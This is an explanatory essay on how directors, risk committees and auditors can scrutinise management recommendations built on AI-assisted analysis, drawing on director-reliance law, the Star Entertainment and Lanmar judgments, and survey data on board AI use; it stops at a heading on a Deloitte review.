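# What auditors, risk committees and boards can ask for when management's recommendation rests on AI-assisted analysis

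## How a recommendation reaches the board and what counts as evidence for it

A board of directors makes a company's largest decisions, such as whether to buy another business or close a division, but does little of the analysis itself. Management (the chief executive and the other executives who run the company) does the analysis or pays outsiders to do it, then sets out the issue, the analysis and its recommendation in a board paper. The directors read the paper, question the people responsible for it, and approve the proposal, send it back or reject it.

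An AI system may now have done part of the research, modelling, summarising or drafting behind management's recommendation. Directors have always had to judge conclusions they had no time to reproduce, and they managed it partly by knowing how people go wrong. For example, an adviser's fee may depend on the deal, or an analyst may work backwards from the answer the boss wants. AI systems go wrong in other ways, some of them unfamiliar, and a well-written paper may show no sign of these errors.

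In a fictional case, management recommends that the company buy one of its suppliers for £200m. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that takes in and generates text using patterns learned from large amounts of text, wrote the market research and helped produce the growth forecast. It also searched the supplier's 900 customer contracts for change-of-control clauses, which let a customer leave if the supplier gets a new owner. The price makes sense only if the supplier grows roughly as forecast and its customers stay.

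### From the analyst to the board

A recommendation starts with analysts in the company's finance or strategy team and with outside advisers. For an acquisition, a bank typically values the target, a consultancy studies its market and a law firm reads its contracts. Any of them may use AI under its own rules, and management may never find out. An executive, often the chief financial officer, then combines the work, settles the assumptions and makes the proposal. From then on, management is responsible for the whole recommendation, including the parts that a bank or a model produced. Management also tends to want the proposal approved, which is a large part of why other bodies review it.

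The risk committee is a group of directors, usually without executive jobs, who examine the risks in the company's plans and advise the board on whether those risks are greater than the company is willing to take. Banks and insurers generally have one, while many other companies give the job to the audit committee. On the £200m purchase, a risk committee would ask what happens if growth is half the forecast, or if the largest customers leave. It does not redo the analysis, and the decision normally stays with the full board.

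The audit committee, also made up of directors, oversees the company's financial reporting and internal controls and deals with both the internal and external auditors. Internal audit is the company's own inspection team, though some companies hire a firm to do the work. Its staff test whether procedures work as management claims, and they report to the audit committee so that executives cannot suppress their findings. They could find out whether the deal team followed the company's rules on AI tools, but they would not normally give a view on whether the supplier is worth £200m.

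People misunderstand the external auditor's role most often. The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements (in the UK, on whether they give a true and fair view), not on whether a recommendation is wise. If a company pays far too much to acquire a supplier but accounts for the purchase correctly, the auditor will have no reason to object.

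The auditor may still examine the growth forecast after the purchase. The company records goodwill, which is the part of the price that exceeds the value of the supplier's identifiable assets. Companies that follow international accounting standards must check every year whether goodwill has lost value, and that check usually needs a forecast of future cash flows. The auditor tests the forecast as support for the goodwill figure, after the company has spent the money. A board can hire an accounting firm to examine a target before the deal, but that is a separate job with its own terms, and the resulting report is not an audit opinion.

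Each stage of this route removes detail. Nine hundred contracts become a spreadsheet of clauses, an adviser's report condenses the spreadsheet into a paragraph, and the board paper reduces the paragraph to a single line for directors, saying that few customers could leave. Whoever condensed the spreadsheet may not have known that a model compiled it, in which case nobody in the boardroom knows either.

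### What counts as evidence

Auditors must obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, which means enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. They generally trust a document from an independent outside source more than one the company wrote about itself, and an original more than a copy. Auditing standards do not bind directors who are weighing a recommendation, but the test is still useful to them. Some parts of the AI-assisted work in the acquisition meet it better than others.

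The contract search is the easiest part to check. The LLM's list is a claim about the contracts, and the evidence for it is the contracts themselves, which a lawyer with enough time can read and compare with the list. The market research is harder to check because it draws on many publications and data sets. The evidence for it is a source trail, which links each claim or figure to the document or data that supports it. The growth forecast has no document to match it against. Directors can get support for its assumptions, such as past sales or signed orders, and proof that the arithmetic follows from those assumptions, but they cannot get evidence that the supplier will grow at that rate, whether a person or an AI made the forecast.

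Directors cannot check everything in a board paper, so they rely on information or advice from others for much of it. The law protects them when they do, but only under certain conditions.

Assurance is stronger but narrower. An independent practitioner does a defined piece of work and then concludes whether something meets stated criteria. A practitioner could give assurance that the LLM's list includes every one of the 900 contracts that has a change-of-control clause, because anyone can say what a complete list would be, but not that the purchase is a good idea, because there is no agreed standard for judging that. Assurance is also not a guarantee; auditors offer "reasonable" assurance on financial statements, meaning a high but not absolute level.

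Auditors must do all this with professional scepticism, which means having a questioning attitude and assessing evidence critically. Directors usually talk about "challenge" instead, and many think their boards would benefit from more of it. Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey of 701 board members, executives and governance professionals in November and December 2025, asked what would improve the board's culture. The most common answer, from 34% of respondents, was to challenge management actively and constructively.

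### Where AI enters the work

An LLM can do different jobs depending on its instructions. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, lists researcher, reasoner, writer and summariser among the main roles in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms' technical teams. The acquisition could involve all four. The LLM gathered and wrote up information for the market research, and it read the contracts and reported which clauses matched.

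Saying that the LLM "helped to produce" the growth forecast is vaguer, and a director should want to know what it did. It may have written spreadsheet formulas, or it may have proposed the growth rate. A careful colleague can find a wrong formula, but a growth rate is a judgement that some person has to be able to defend.

Management may also use an LLM to draft the board paper itself. In the Nasdaq survey, 78% of respondents saw room for improvement in their board materials, and 39% wanted an executive summary in each section. An LLM can write these summaries quickly, and they are the part of the paper that a busy director is most likely to read.

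An agentic system plans and carries out several steps towards a goal without instructions at each step. With an ordinary LLM, a lawyer might submit one contract at a time and ask for the termination clause. An agentic system told to assess the supplier's customer contracts might sort them by revenue, read the largest in full, run a keyword search on the rest and write up the result. The LLM that directs such a system, which the Financial Reporting Council calls its orchestrator, interprets the goal, may design the programme of work and combines the results. Running only a keyword search on the smaller contracts would be a decision about scope. A lawyer would otherwise have made that decision and could explain it, but with an agentic system it is possible that no person made it.

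Directors can also use AI to prepare once the paper has left management. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that directors mostly use AI to summarise papers, but that a director at one acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it has an AI agent to support boardroom activities, and its executives and directors reportedly use it for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings.

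*A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (Ciccarelli, 2026) quotes Keith Enright, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, on directors who may put a 700-page board pack into ChatGPT and ask for five pages to read on the plane. Enright worries mainly about confidentiality and legal privilege, but the practice also creates an evidential problem. The board pack may already contain a model's summary of 900 contracts, and if the director's five-page summary drops a warning, management cannot put it back because management never sees that summary.

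### Five ways the output can be deficient

The Financial Reporting Council sorts the deficiencies of LLM output into five categories. It wrote them for audit work, but they describe LLM output in general and apply equally to a board paper. The invented examples below each show something that could go wrong in the acquisition.

| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The LLM made the information up | The market research cites an industry survey that does not exist |
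| Omission | Something is missing that should be there | The list of change-of-control clauses leaves out the largest customer's contract |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | A source gives 9% growth as its most optimistic case, and the research presents 9% as the expected rate |
| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The forecast extends two unusually good years over the next ten without giving a reason |
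| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or contradicts earlier output without justification | The research gives one size for the market in its summary and another in its main text |

Hallucination gets most of the publicity, and it has appeared in the work of professional advisers. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, investigated a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programmes. GPTZero found that 16 of the report's 27 citations pointed to sources that do not exist and that another four "may not exist online". It also estimated a 72% probability that AI wrote the whole text. That estimate comes from the company's own product and deserves less weight than the citation findings, which anyone can test by looking for the sources.

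An omission is harder to detect than a false citation, because it leaves nothing on the page to look up. If the LLM misses the largest customer's contract, the deal looks safer than it is, and a director who checks every entry on the list will still find every entry correct. Someone has to go back to the contracts to find the gap. The Financial Reporting Council attributes omissions partly to the context window, the limited amount of information that an LLM can consider when it generates an output. The text of 900 contracts may well exceed that limit, in which case the system has to work through them in portions or by search and can lose material in the process.

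People can also misread a correct output. In an example from the same guidance, an auditor uses an AI tool to find and summarise leases in a set of contracts, mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations in them. The same mistake could happen with the acquisition, where the LLM searched for only one type of clause. If management writes "we reviewed all 900 contracts" in the board paper, a director could reasonably assume that the review covered price caps, penalties and exclusivity terms, which no one had looked for.

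### How common the practice is

Published figures on AI in board work range from about 10% to about 90%. The low figure comes from a Nasdaq study published in May 2026 and discussed in *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken. Fasken reports that 10% of respondents said they were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no current plans. The bulletin doesn't give the number of respondents. Morrison (2026), also titled *AI in the Boardroom*, describes what appears to be the same study as a virtual roundtable and a benchmarking survey that Nasdaq's governance business ran with the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance professionals.

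The study also states that only 8% of directors and executives said their board uses an approved AI tool. That number probably comes from the larger Nasdaq survey of late 2025, which asked its 701 respondents, "Does your board use AI tools for its board work?" Of these, 8% answered that their board uses tools approved by the organisation, 46% that it is evaluating tools, 34% that it has no plans to use them in the next 12 months, and 12% that they were unsure. None of these options clearly covered a director who uses a private ChatGPT account.

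Yet according to the same May study, as quoted by Fasken, "by some accounts" about two thirds of board members use AI in their roles as directors. That figure probably comes from an August 2025 poll by the magazine *Corporate Board Member* and Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells board software. Ciccarelli calls it a focus-group style survey of a select group of US public company directors. Ten per cent used generative AI regularly, 25% sometimes or for certain tasks, and 31% were "dabbling", a total of 66%. Without the dabblers, the total is 35%.

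The two numbers conflict less than they seem to. One survey asked directors about their own habits and counted occasional experiments. The other asked about AI in board work, and many of its respondents probably organise board meetings but do not sit on boards. Such people often cannot see what directors do at home, so a low figure from them is weak evidence that directors don't use AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) supports this. It surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, in March and April 2026. Of the 73 public company respondents, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related activities in the past six months.

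The higher estimates have since risen. In the June 2026 Diligent and *Corporate Board Member* poll, 82% of directors said they had used generative AI for board work in the past six months. *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, published by Corporate Board Member, reports that roughly 30% said they had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials. OnBoard (2026), which also sells board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and put use at 89%. Software sellers have an interest in high numbers, and people who already use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Still, a chair would be rash to assume in late 2026 that no one at the meeting has put the papers through an LLM.

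None of this measures how often AI contributed to the recommendation itself. The May study comes closest, with figures on how AI is used in board work. Fasken reports 67% for drafting executive summaries, 65% for summarising documents or background materials and 45% for developing presentations. Those percentages must refer to a subset of respondents, presumably those who use AI or mean to, since only 56% of the whole sample did either. They suggest that where AI is used, much of that use is in preparing the papers.

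At the start of 2026, the Management Consultancies Association, a trade body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, published a survey of its member firms' own use of AI. Raconteur reports that 76% of firms use AI for research and information gathering, around 69% for data analysis, and around two thirds for written content generation and automation, but it does not say how many firms answered. The percentages count firms, not projects, so a consultancy that uses AI on one assignment in ten may count the same as one that uses it on all of them. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told Raconteur that use varies by team, partner and the nature of the engagement. A board that hires a large consultancy to study the supplier's market should therefore expect that the firm uses AI somewhere, and will have to ask whether it used AI on this study.

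## First view: hold the responsible people to account

A director who suspects that an LLM did part of the analysis can respond without learning anything about LLMs. Management answers for the whole recommendation, whoever or whatever did the work, so the director has to find out whether the person presenting the recommendation knows the analysis well enough to defend it.

The argument starts from the law on when directors may rely on other people. The conditions, which legislatures and courts worked out long before LLMs existed, mostly concern who the other person is and whether that person is competent. An AI system holds no position in the company and owes it no duties, and a court cannot fine it or ban it from managing companies. Directors who want the law's protection when they rely on AI-assisted analysis therefore have to rely on a human who has checked the output and accepts responsibility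 for it.

The approach also has practical advantages. Directors need no technical training to use it, it still works after the company changes its software, and an executive who expects hard questions about a forecast has a good reason to examine it first. For the £200m purchase of the supplier, the board would want one named executive, probably the chief financial officer, who can explain the growth forecast and how anyone knows the list of contracts is complete.

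### When directors may rely on other people

Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated, has the most generous rule considered here. Under section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith upon the records of the corporation" and on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely in good faith on outsiders if they reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence" and someone selected the outsider with reasonable care on the company's behalf. A board that relies on a bank's valuation of the supplier meets these two conditions if it reasonably believed the bank could value such a business and chose the bank with reasonable care.

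Australian law demands more of directors. Section 180(1) of the Corporations Act 2001 requires directors and officers to be as careful and diligent as a reasonable person would be in the same office, with the same responsibilities, at a company in the same circumstances. Section 189 helps a director who relied on information or advice from an employee whom the director believes, on reasonable grounds, to be "reliable and competent in relation to the matters concerned". It also covers reliance on a professional adviser or expert within their field, another director or officer within their authority, or a board committee on which the director did not serve.

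The director must have relied in good faith and "after making an independent assessment of the information or advice", given what the director knows about the company and how complex the company is. A court then presumes the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise. An independent assessment must involve more than reading the paper and agreeing with it, but it cannot require redoing the work, since the section would then be useless.

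The business judgment rule separately protects the decision itself. Under section 180(2), directors meet their duty of care if they decide in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. A board that does all this and buys the supplier is not liable for carelessness merely because the supplier then loses half its customers. Delaware's rule of the same name comes from case law.

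Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise "reasonable care, skill and diligence". UK statute has no list of people on whom directors may rely and no business judgment rule, so a court decides whether it was reasonable to trust the finance team as part of deciding whether the director was careful. The court considers both the knowledge, skill and experience that can reasonably be expected of someone doing that director's job and whatever the director actually has. A former data scientist on the board might therefore have to examine an AI-assisted forecast more closely than a director without that background.

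### Why an AI system does not fit the rules

The LLM that worked on the acquisition is plainly not an employee, an officer or a committee. It is also hard to describe as an outside expert, because Section 141(e) refers to "any other person" and an AI system is not a legal person. It cannot hold a professional qualification or accept an engagement. The company that sells the LLM is a legal person, but it sold access to a tool, and nobody there has read the supplier's 900 contracts or agreed to advise on them.

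The Delaware text may have a gap. A director might argue that the LLM's list of clauses became one of the "records of the corporation" once somebody saved it in the deal file. That argument seems weak, and the director would still have to show good faith, which is difficult for someone who knew that nobody had checked the list.

The wording of section 189 offers a better route because it covers information "given or prepared by" an employee. A finance manager who puts an LLM's forecast into the board paper has given the directors information, even though the software prepared some of it. On this reading, the directors can rely on the manager if they have reasonable grounds for thinking the manager competent in the matter and also make their own assessment. Both conditions are harder to meet if the manager cannot say where the growth rate came from.

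Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, took up these problems in the *2026 Harold Ford Lecture* (2026). The New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson reports that he thought it "extremely doubtful" that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI tool's advice. The rule protects a judgment, and such a director may not have made one. Neilson, in *AI regulation lag no excuse for directors, chief justice says*, reports a passage that connects close knowledge of the company's AI use with the "irreducible requirement" of care and diligence. This would extend the duty considerably if Bell meant it as a statement of law, although a lecture does not bind courts. He may not have meant it that way, since Better Boards, a governance consultancy, describes the lecture as raising questions for directors but avoiding answers. One question was whether a bot could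 be a "shadow director", the legal term for someone outside the board whose instructions the board habitually follows.

Simpson Grierson adds that directors may need to make proper enquiry when they have some indication that the person supplying information relied on AI. Most large consultancies use AI, so this would make enquiry routine.

### *ASIC v Bekier*: the executives lose and the board wins

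The fullest recent ruling on how far directors can trust management came from the Federal Court of Australia in March 2026, in a case that did not involve AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the company regulator, had sued eleven current and former directors and officers of The Star Entertainment Group, a listed casino operator. Star did business with junkets, which bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. The largest was Suncity, whose turnover at Star rose from about A$2.1bn in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9bn in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. Suncity had an exclusive gaming room at the casino, Salon 95, and media reports had linked Suncity to crime. A KPMG report had identified weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering.

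The second part of the case concerned bank cards. Between 2013 and 2019, customers used China UnionPay cards to draw more than A$900m at National Australia Bank machines on Star's premises. UnionPay prohibited the use of its cards for gambling. When the bank asked what the money was for, Star gave it misleading answers.

Two executives settled before the trial and admitted breaches. Justice Michael Lee then decided the claims against Matthias Bekier, the chief executive; Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary and later also chief risk officer; and seven non-executive directors. By Hanrahan's count in *ASIC and The Star* (2026), he found that Bekier had breached section 180(1) in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged against him, and Martin in all three alleged against her. The claims against the non-executive directors failed.

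Bekier argued in his defence that colleagues had repeatedly assured him that the anti-money-laundering programme worked, and that he had relied on others to carry out KPMG's recommendations (Furness, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*). Lee found that Bekier had not independently assessed what his subordinates told him. The documents also showed that he had critical information about serious risks and neither acted on it nor told the board. If a chief executive cannot excuse himself by pointing to assurances from his own staff, he probably cannot do so by pointing to a model's output.

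Martin argued that her jobs were separate and that other people had the same information she did. Lee rejected both arguments. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* says that a member of Martin's team drafted a paper that mentioned Suncity and its head, Alvin Chau. Martin removed the information, and the directors could not have known from the finished paper that anything was missing.

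The non-executive directors won even though one of their main arguments failed. They said that nobody could be expected to absorb board packs of hundreds of pages, some of which reached them minutes before the meeting. Lee answered that a board controls the information it receives and must insist on a form it can digest. ASIC lost because it could not prove that a reasonable non-executive, knowing what these directors knew at the time, would have taken the steps it specified. It had also undermined its own case by arguing both that the executives kept information from the board and that the board should have seen the danger anyway.

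The principle Lee applied is less strict than the text of section 189. According to Furness and colleagues, directors may rely on management's judgment, information and advice without verifying it, unless they know of facts that would rule out relying on it, or would have known of them by taking ordinary care. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* points out that nobody argued section 189 itself, so Lee did not decide how its presumption works. The case therefore gives no guidance on how much "independent assessment" a director must make of a board paper, AI-assisted or not.

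In the later judgment on penalties, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) wrote that dismissing the claims against the non-executive directors "did not involve any endorsement of the quality of the Board's governance culture". None of them gave evidence at the trial, so he reconstructed their conduct mainly from minutes and emails, in which he found little sign of sustained questioning.

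The business judgment defence also failed, because the rule protects only decisions and the minutes recorded no decision to keep dealing with Suncity. A board that votes on a £200m acquisition has clearly made a decision, but it would have difficulty showing that it had informed itself first.

### What Lee said about AI, and how much weight it carries

Lee raised AI while discussing oversized board packs, which he compared to "an electronic publishing project", according to *AI and board reporting* from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). He recognised that directors may already use AI to prepare for meetings and that management may use it to write the papers. He saw "nothing objectionable" in such help, according to the New Zealand Institute of Directors (2026) in *AI in the boardroom*. *AI in the boardroom* by Mark Neely (2026) quotes the judgment, in which Lee objected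 to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-made summaries without any agreed policy. Technology, Lee wrote, "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". He wanted boards to discuss their use of AI openly and adopt formal policies on it.

None of this was part of the ruling. The remarks are obiter dicta, comments a judge makes in passing that later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. ASIC's case did not concern any use of AI, and the events took place before ChatGPT was released. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first Australian case to deal with AI in the boardroom, which is accurate only in the sense that the judgment discusses the subject. The law firm Maddocks acknowledges that there are no specific legal rules on AI summaries of board packs, and describes the remarks as general but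 reliable guidance, which somewhat overstates their reliability. Most of what Lee said also concerns directors who use AI to read board papers, and he said much less about executives who use it to produce the analysis in them.

*AI in the boardroom*, another article from Corrs Chambers Westgarth, goes further and suggests that a board's inability to explain how it governed AI may matter more than whether the decision was correct. The law firm's prediction is plausible, given how closely Lee examined the process at Star, but no finding in *Bekier* depended on it.

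The findings against the two executives are not yet final. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* sets out the orders that followed in June 2026: a penalty of A$700,000 and a six-year ban from managing corporations for Bekier, and A$400,000 and seven years for Martin. Both filed notices of appeal on 14 July. According to Neilson (2026), in *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*, Martin disputes that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board. One of Bekier's eleven grounds concerns the finding that, after a warning letter from the bank in 2020, he should have asked to see everything Star had told it. If the appeal court takes up this ground, its decision may help clarify when a senior executive must read the original documents instead of relying on summaries. ASIC has said it will not appeal over the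 non-executive directors.

### *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*: directors who followed ChatGPT

A smaller Australian case, which the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided on 10 July 2026, also involved AI. It is also reported as *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)* [2026] NSWSC 800. Lanmar is a defence consultancy with about 40 employees. Its three directors, Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, each controlled a company that owned a third of the shares. Landes's company was WLLHLL Holdings.

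Cole and Cooper report in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that in early 2025, while Lanmar was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor decided that Landes was not pulling his weight. They exchanged text messages about getting rid of him, then asked ChatGPT what to do. It produced a document called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee with a performance problem, although he was a director and controlled a third of the company. Some of the proposed steps, such as diverting business to companies in which Landes had no part, could have put the two men in breach of their own duties as directors. The last step was to remove Landes from daily management and leave him as more or less a passive shareholder. Neely adds that ChatGPT cited a nonexistent clause in the company's constitution.

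They presented the plan to Landes, who replied in writing that he was a director and not a member of staff. They carried on, and over the following months they shut him out of the naval bid, hired people without him and told the company's bankers not to speak to him.

Justice Ashley Black found that Drebber and O'Connor had oppressed Landes's company as a shareholder, which section 232 of the Corporations Act prohibits. They had excluded Landes from management without making a reasonable offer to buy the shares, and had stopped dividends that all three had agreed to pay. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and that the men's research "did not extend to taking legal advice". He ordered a receiver to sell all the shares in the company, so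 Drebber and O'Connor lost their holdings too.

This has limited significance. Oppression is about commercial unfairness to a shareholder, and two directors could have committed it in the same way without ChatGPT. Cole and Cooper call the decision to treat Landes as an employee the ultimate catalyst for the dispute, but the text messages show that his colleagues wanted him out before they consulted anything. Lawyerly reports that they relied on ChatGPT only "in part". Black did not have to decide whether a director can rely on an AI system under section 189, and in his comment on ChatGPT he was criticising a choice of adviser. Neely, who thinks the two Australian cases support the same conclusion, concedes that the evidence is thin.

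A Delaware case from March 2026, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, is similar. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for US$500m plus up to US$250m in payments that depended on later events. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Krafton broke the acquisition agreement by firing the studio's leaders, and QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) reports that the strategy came from ChatGPT, not Krafton's lawyers. Because the finding was a breach of contract, the case is of little help in predicting how a Delaware judge would apply section 141(e) to an AI-assisted board paper.

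*Drebber* exposes a weakness in a crude version of the first view. The ChatGPT plan had two named owners with a large personal stake in the result, but it was still wrong because neither man knew enough company law to notice that it answered the wrong question. A board needs an owner who is both willing and competent in the matter, and section 189 already requires competence.

### What to ask management

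At the end of the penalty judgment Lee observed that governance seldom fails because information is entirely absent. More often, in a phrase that AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* quotes, "obvious questions are left unasked". On this view the obvious questions about the supplier purchase are about people:

- Who answers for this analysis? If several people do, which part belongs to whom?
- Would the company have trusted that person to do or supervise this work before it had AI?
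- What did the person check, and against what? "I read it through and it looked right" is a much weaker answer than "I compared sixty contracts with the list, including the ten largest customers".
- Who chose the growth rate, and what would persuade that person to change it?
- What did the AI system get wrong, and who noticed? Someone who checked 900 entries properly will usually have found something.
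- Did anyone who worked on the analysis disagree with the conclusion, and did anything material come out of the paper between the first draft and this one?
- If a bank, consultancy or law firm supplied part of the analysis, does it stand behind that part as its own work, including whatever its AI system produced?

The question about drafts is the one that might have helped at Star. An executive who intends to hide something can lie in reply, but lying directly to the board is more serious than quietly deleting material, and the minutes will record the answer.

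An executive can also rehearse answers, and the first answer to any of these questions may come from a briefing note, possibly written by an LLM. Directors therefore learn more from follow-up questions. They could ask which contracts were hardest to classify, or what the forecast would look like without its best year. Internal auditors can also ask to see the sixty contracts. The external auditor can ask the same questions after the purchase, when testing the goodwill figure.

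### The owner who cannot explain the work

A finance chief can sincerely vouch for an analysis without understanding it. Suppose she compares thirty of the contracts with the LLM's list and finds no mistakes. She reads the forecast, and it resembles others she has seen. She then vouches for both to the board. The directors now know that she is confident and that they can blame her later, but they have learned little about whether the supplier's largest customer can leave.

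People are also held to account years after the conduct in question. Much of the conduct at Star dates from 2018 to 2020, ASIC sued in December 2022, and the appeals are still to come. The prospect of a A$700,000 penalty may make other executives more careful, but it doesn't help a board judge the paper in front of it. It gives the paper's owner a motive to find errors but not the ability. Researchers have run experiments on how often human reviewers find them.

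A supporter of the first view can answer that none of this is new. A partner in a law firm signs off on trainees' work without rereading every contract. A chief executive presents a pension valuation that she could not reproduce, because an actuary did it. Companies could not function otherwise, and the law accepts this by allowing directors to rely on specialists within their field. If an owner had to be able to explain every step, boards would also have to reject a good deal of human analysis.

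This reply is right for much of the acquisition. The supervisor can compare the list with the contracts whether a trainee or an LLM compiled it, and a sample of thirty proves equally little about the one contract that is missing. The supervisor's responsibility is also the same. Bekier's defence failed over assurances from people, and for the same reason he would have had to make his own assessment of a machine's output.

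The comparison with a specialist is weaker. A board can reasonably believe that an actuary is competent because she has passed examinations, answers to a professional body and has a career to lose. If the chief executive can't explain her valuation, she can come to the meeting and explain it herself, because she did the work and remembers doing it. There may be nobody who can do the same for an LLM's forecast that the finance chief can't explain. The finance chief can ask the model to account for the forecast, but that produces more text from the model, and whether that text is evidence of how it reached the forecast is a separate question.

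Junior staff also notice things nobody asked them about. A member of Martin's team put Suncity into the draft board paper. If Drebber and O'Connor had asked a lawyer about an underperforming colleague, the lawyer would very probably have asked within minutes whether the colleague owned any of the company. An LLM sometimes raises such points, but it has no duty to do so and will not come back a week later with a concern.

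The most important difference is in what people at the company know. At Star, particular executives knew the information that the board lacked or had it in their email, so a court could ask why they had not passed it on. If an LLM overlooks the largest customer's contract and nobody else reads it, no employee is withholding anything. Even if the directors ask all the right questions and the finance chief answers them honestly, the contract will still be missing from the list. A trainee can overlook a contract too, but a trainee who reads all 900 will at least have looked at the largest one.

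Naming an owner therefore helps most with the growth rate, which is a matter of judgment. Her assurance that the list is complete is only as reliable as the checking behind it.

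## Second view: require a statement of how AI was used

Directors ask the owner of an analysis better questions when they know which parts AI produced. On the £200m purchase, a director who knows that an LLM compiled the list of contracts will ask how management knows the list is complete, while one who assumes that lawyers read all 900 contracts has much less reason to ask. Supporters of the second view therefore want management to state in the board paper what AI did, who checked the results and what is still uncertain.

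Their best argument is that the analyst who ran the contract search already knows what the LLM did and can write it down in a few minutes. An internal auditor who tries to reconstruct it six months later may need days, and a director with only the finished paper cannot reconstruct it at all. The writing offers few clues, since an LLM can write a fluent paragraph about a contract that nobody opened.

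Under the law on reliance, the test in *Bekier* depends on what directors knew or should have known. Directors who have never heard that an LLM compiled the list may therefore be in a comfortable legal position while they approve a purchase that depends on a missing contract. A statement of how AI was used makes their position less comfortable by giving them a reason to enquire, but it also gives the company a better chance of finding the contract before it pays.

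Management also learns from writing the statement. To complete it honestly, the chief financial officer has to ask the bank, the consultancy and the law firm what they used AI for.

### What boards may expect management to tell them

*Directors checked their duties twice*, by the Australian law firm McCullough Robertson, gives the most specific list of what a board may reasonably expect from management when AI supported the analysis in a report. The list has five items, and the right-hand column applies them to the supplier.

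| Expectation | What the law firm asks for | On the supplier purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How management used AI tools, which data they drew on, their known limits, error rates or blind spots, and how management tested them | Whether the LLM read each contract in full or searched for keywords |
| Human oversight | Confirmation that competent executives reviewed and challenged the outputs | Who compared the list with the contracts, and what they changed |
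| Uncertainty | Low-confidence outputs, areas where the model struggled, and assumptions that need the board's attention | Contracts that the LLM could not read properly, and the growth rate |
| Comparison with non-AI evidence | Where appropriate, a check against historical data, industry norms and human judgment | The supplier's past growth and its signed orders |
| Fit with management's judgment | How the AI-supported analysis contributes to management's judgment without replacing it | Why management chose this growth rate and still recommends the price |

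Some of these items are more useful than others. Only management and its advisers can describe the method and the uncertainties, because nobody else saw the work. A confirmation of human oversight is very easy to give, and "management has reviewed all AI outputs" would satisfy the wording but give a director almost no information. Comparison with non-AI evidence is probably the most valuable item, since it can expose an error even when everyone involved trusted the tool. The explanation of management's judgment largely repeats the first view in writing. Most companies will have no error rate to report unless somebody has tested the tool on this kind of task, which is a separate demand.

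McCullough Robertson also claims that AI "raises the baseline" for what a reasonable director must ask. It cites no court decision for this, and its article comes from a Christmas series of commentary on technology law. A board can sensibly adopt the list as its own standard, but a judge might not apply it.

The AICD's *Director's Guide to AI Governance*, as McCullough Robertson summarises it, begins with the weaknesses of AI: opacity, biased data and outputs that nobody can explain. It concludes that directors must scrutinise an AI recommendation as they would a human expert's advice, with added due diligence. The law firm suggests measures it considers consistent with the guide, including an inventory of all the AI systems the company relies on, each with a risk classification, and human oversight of every material decision. Most of these measures apply to the whole company rather than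 to a particular paper. Directors might learn from an inventory that the finance team has an approved LLM, but not whether the LLM proposed the supplier's growth rate, and a consultancy's in-house AI platform might not appear in the inventory.

*Digital Boardroom Governance*, a guidance note dated 9 November 2026 from the Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries, lists the records that a digital meeting produces: recordings, transcripts, chat histories, AI-generated summaries and multiple versions of the board papers. The institute asks which record is authoritative if they differ, and insists that the duties of those who govern have not changed. This is mostly a different problem from how management reached its recommendation, but the point about versions matters because a disclosure statement describes one version of a paper and may be wrong about the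 next. If an analyst reruns the contract search two days before the meeting, somebody has to rewrite the statement too. A director who reads only an AI-generated summary of the paper may never see the statement.

### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Consultants' reports are the best public evidence of what can happen when readers do not know what AI did. The Australian case is particularly well documented because two government departments released the correspondence.

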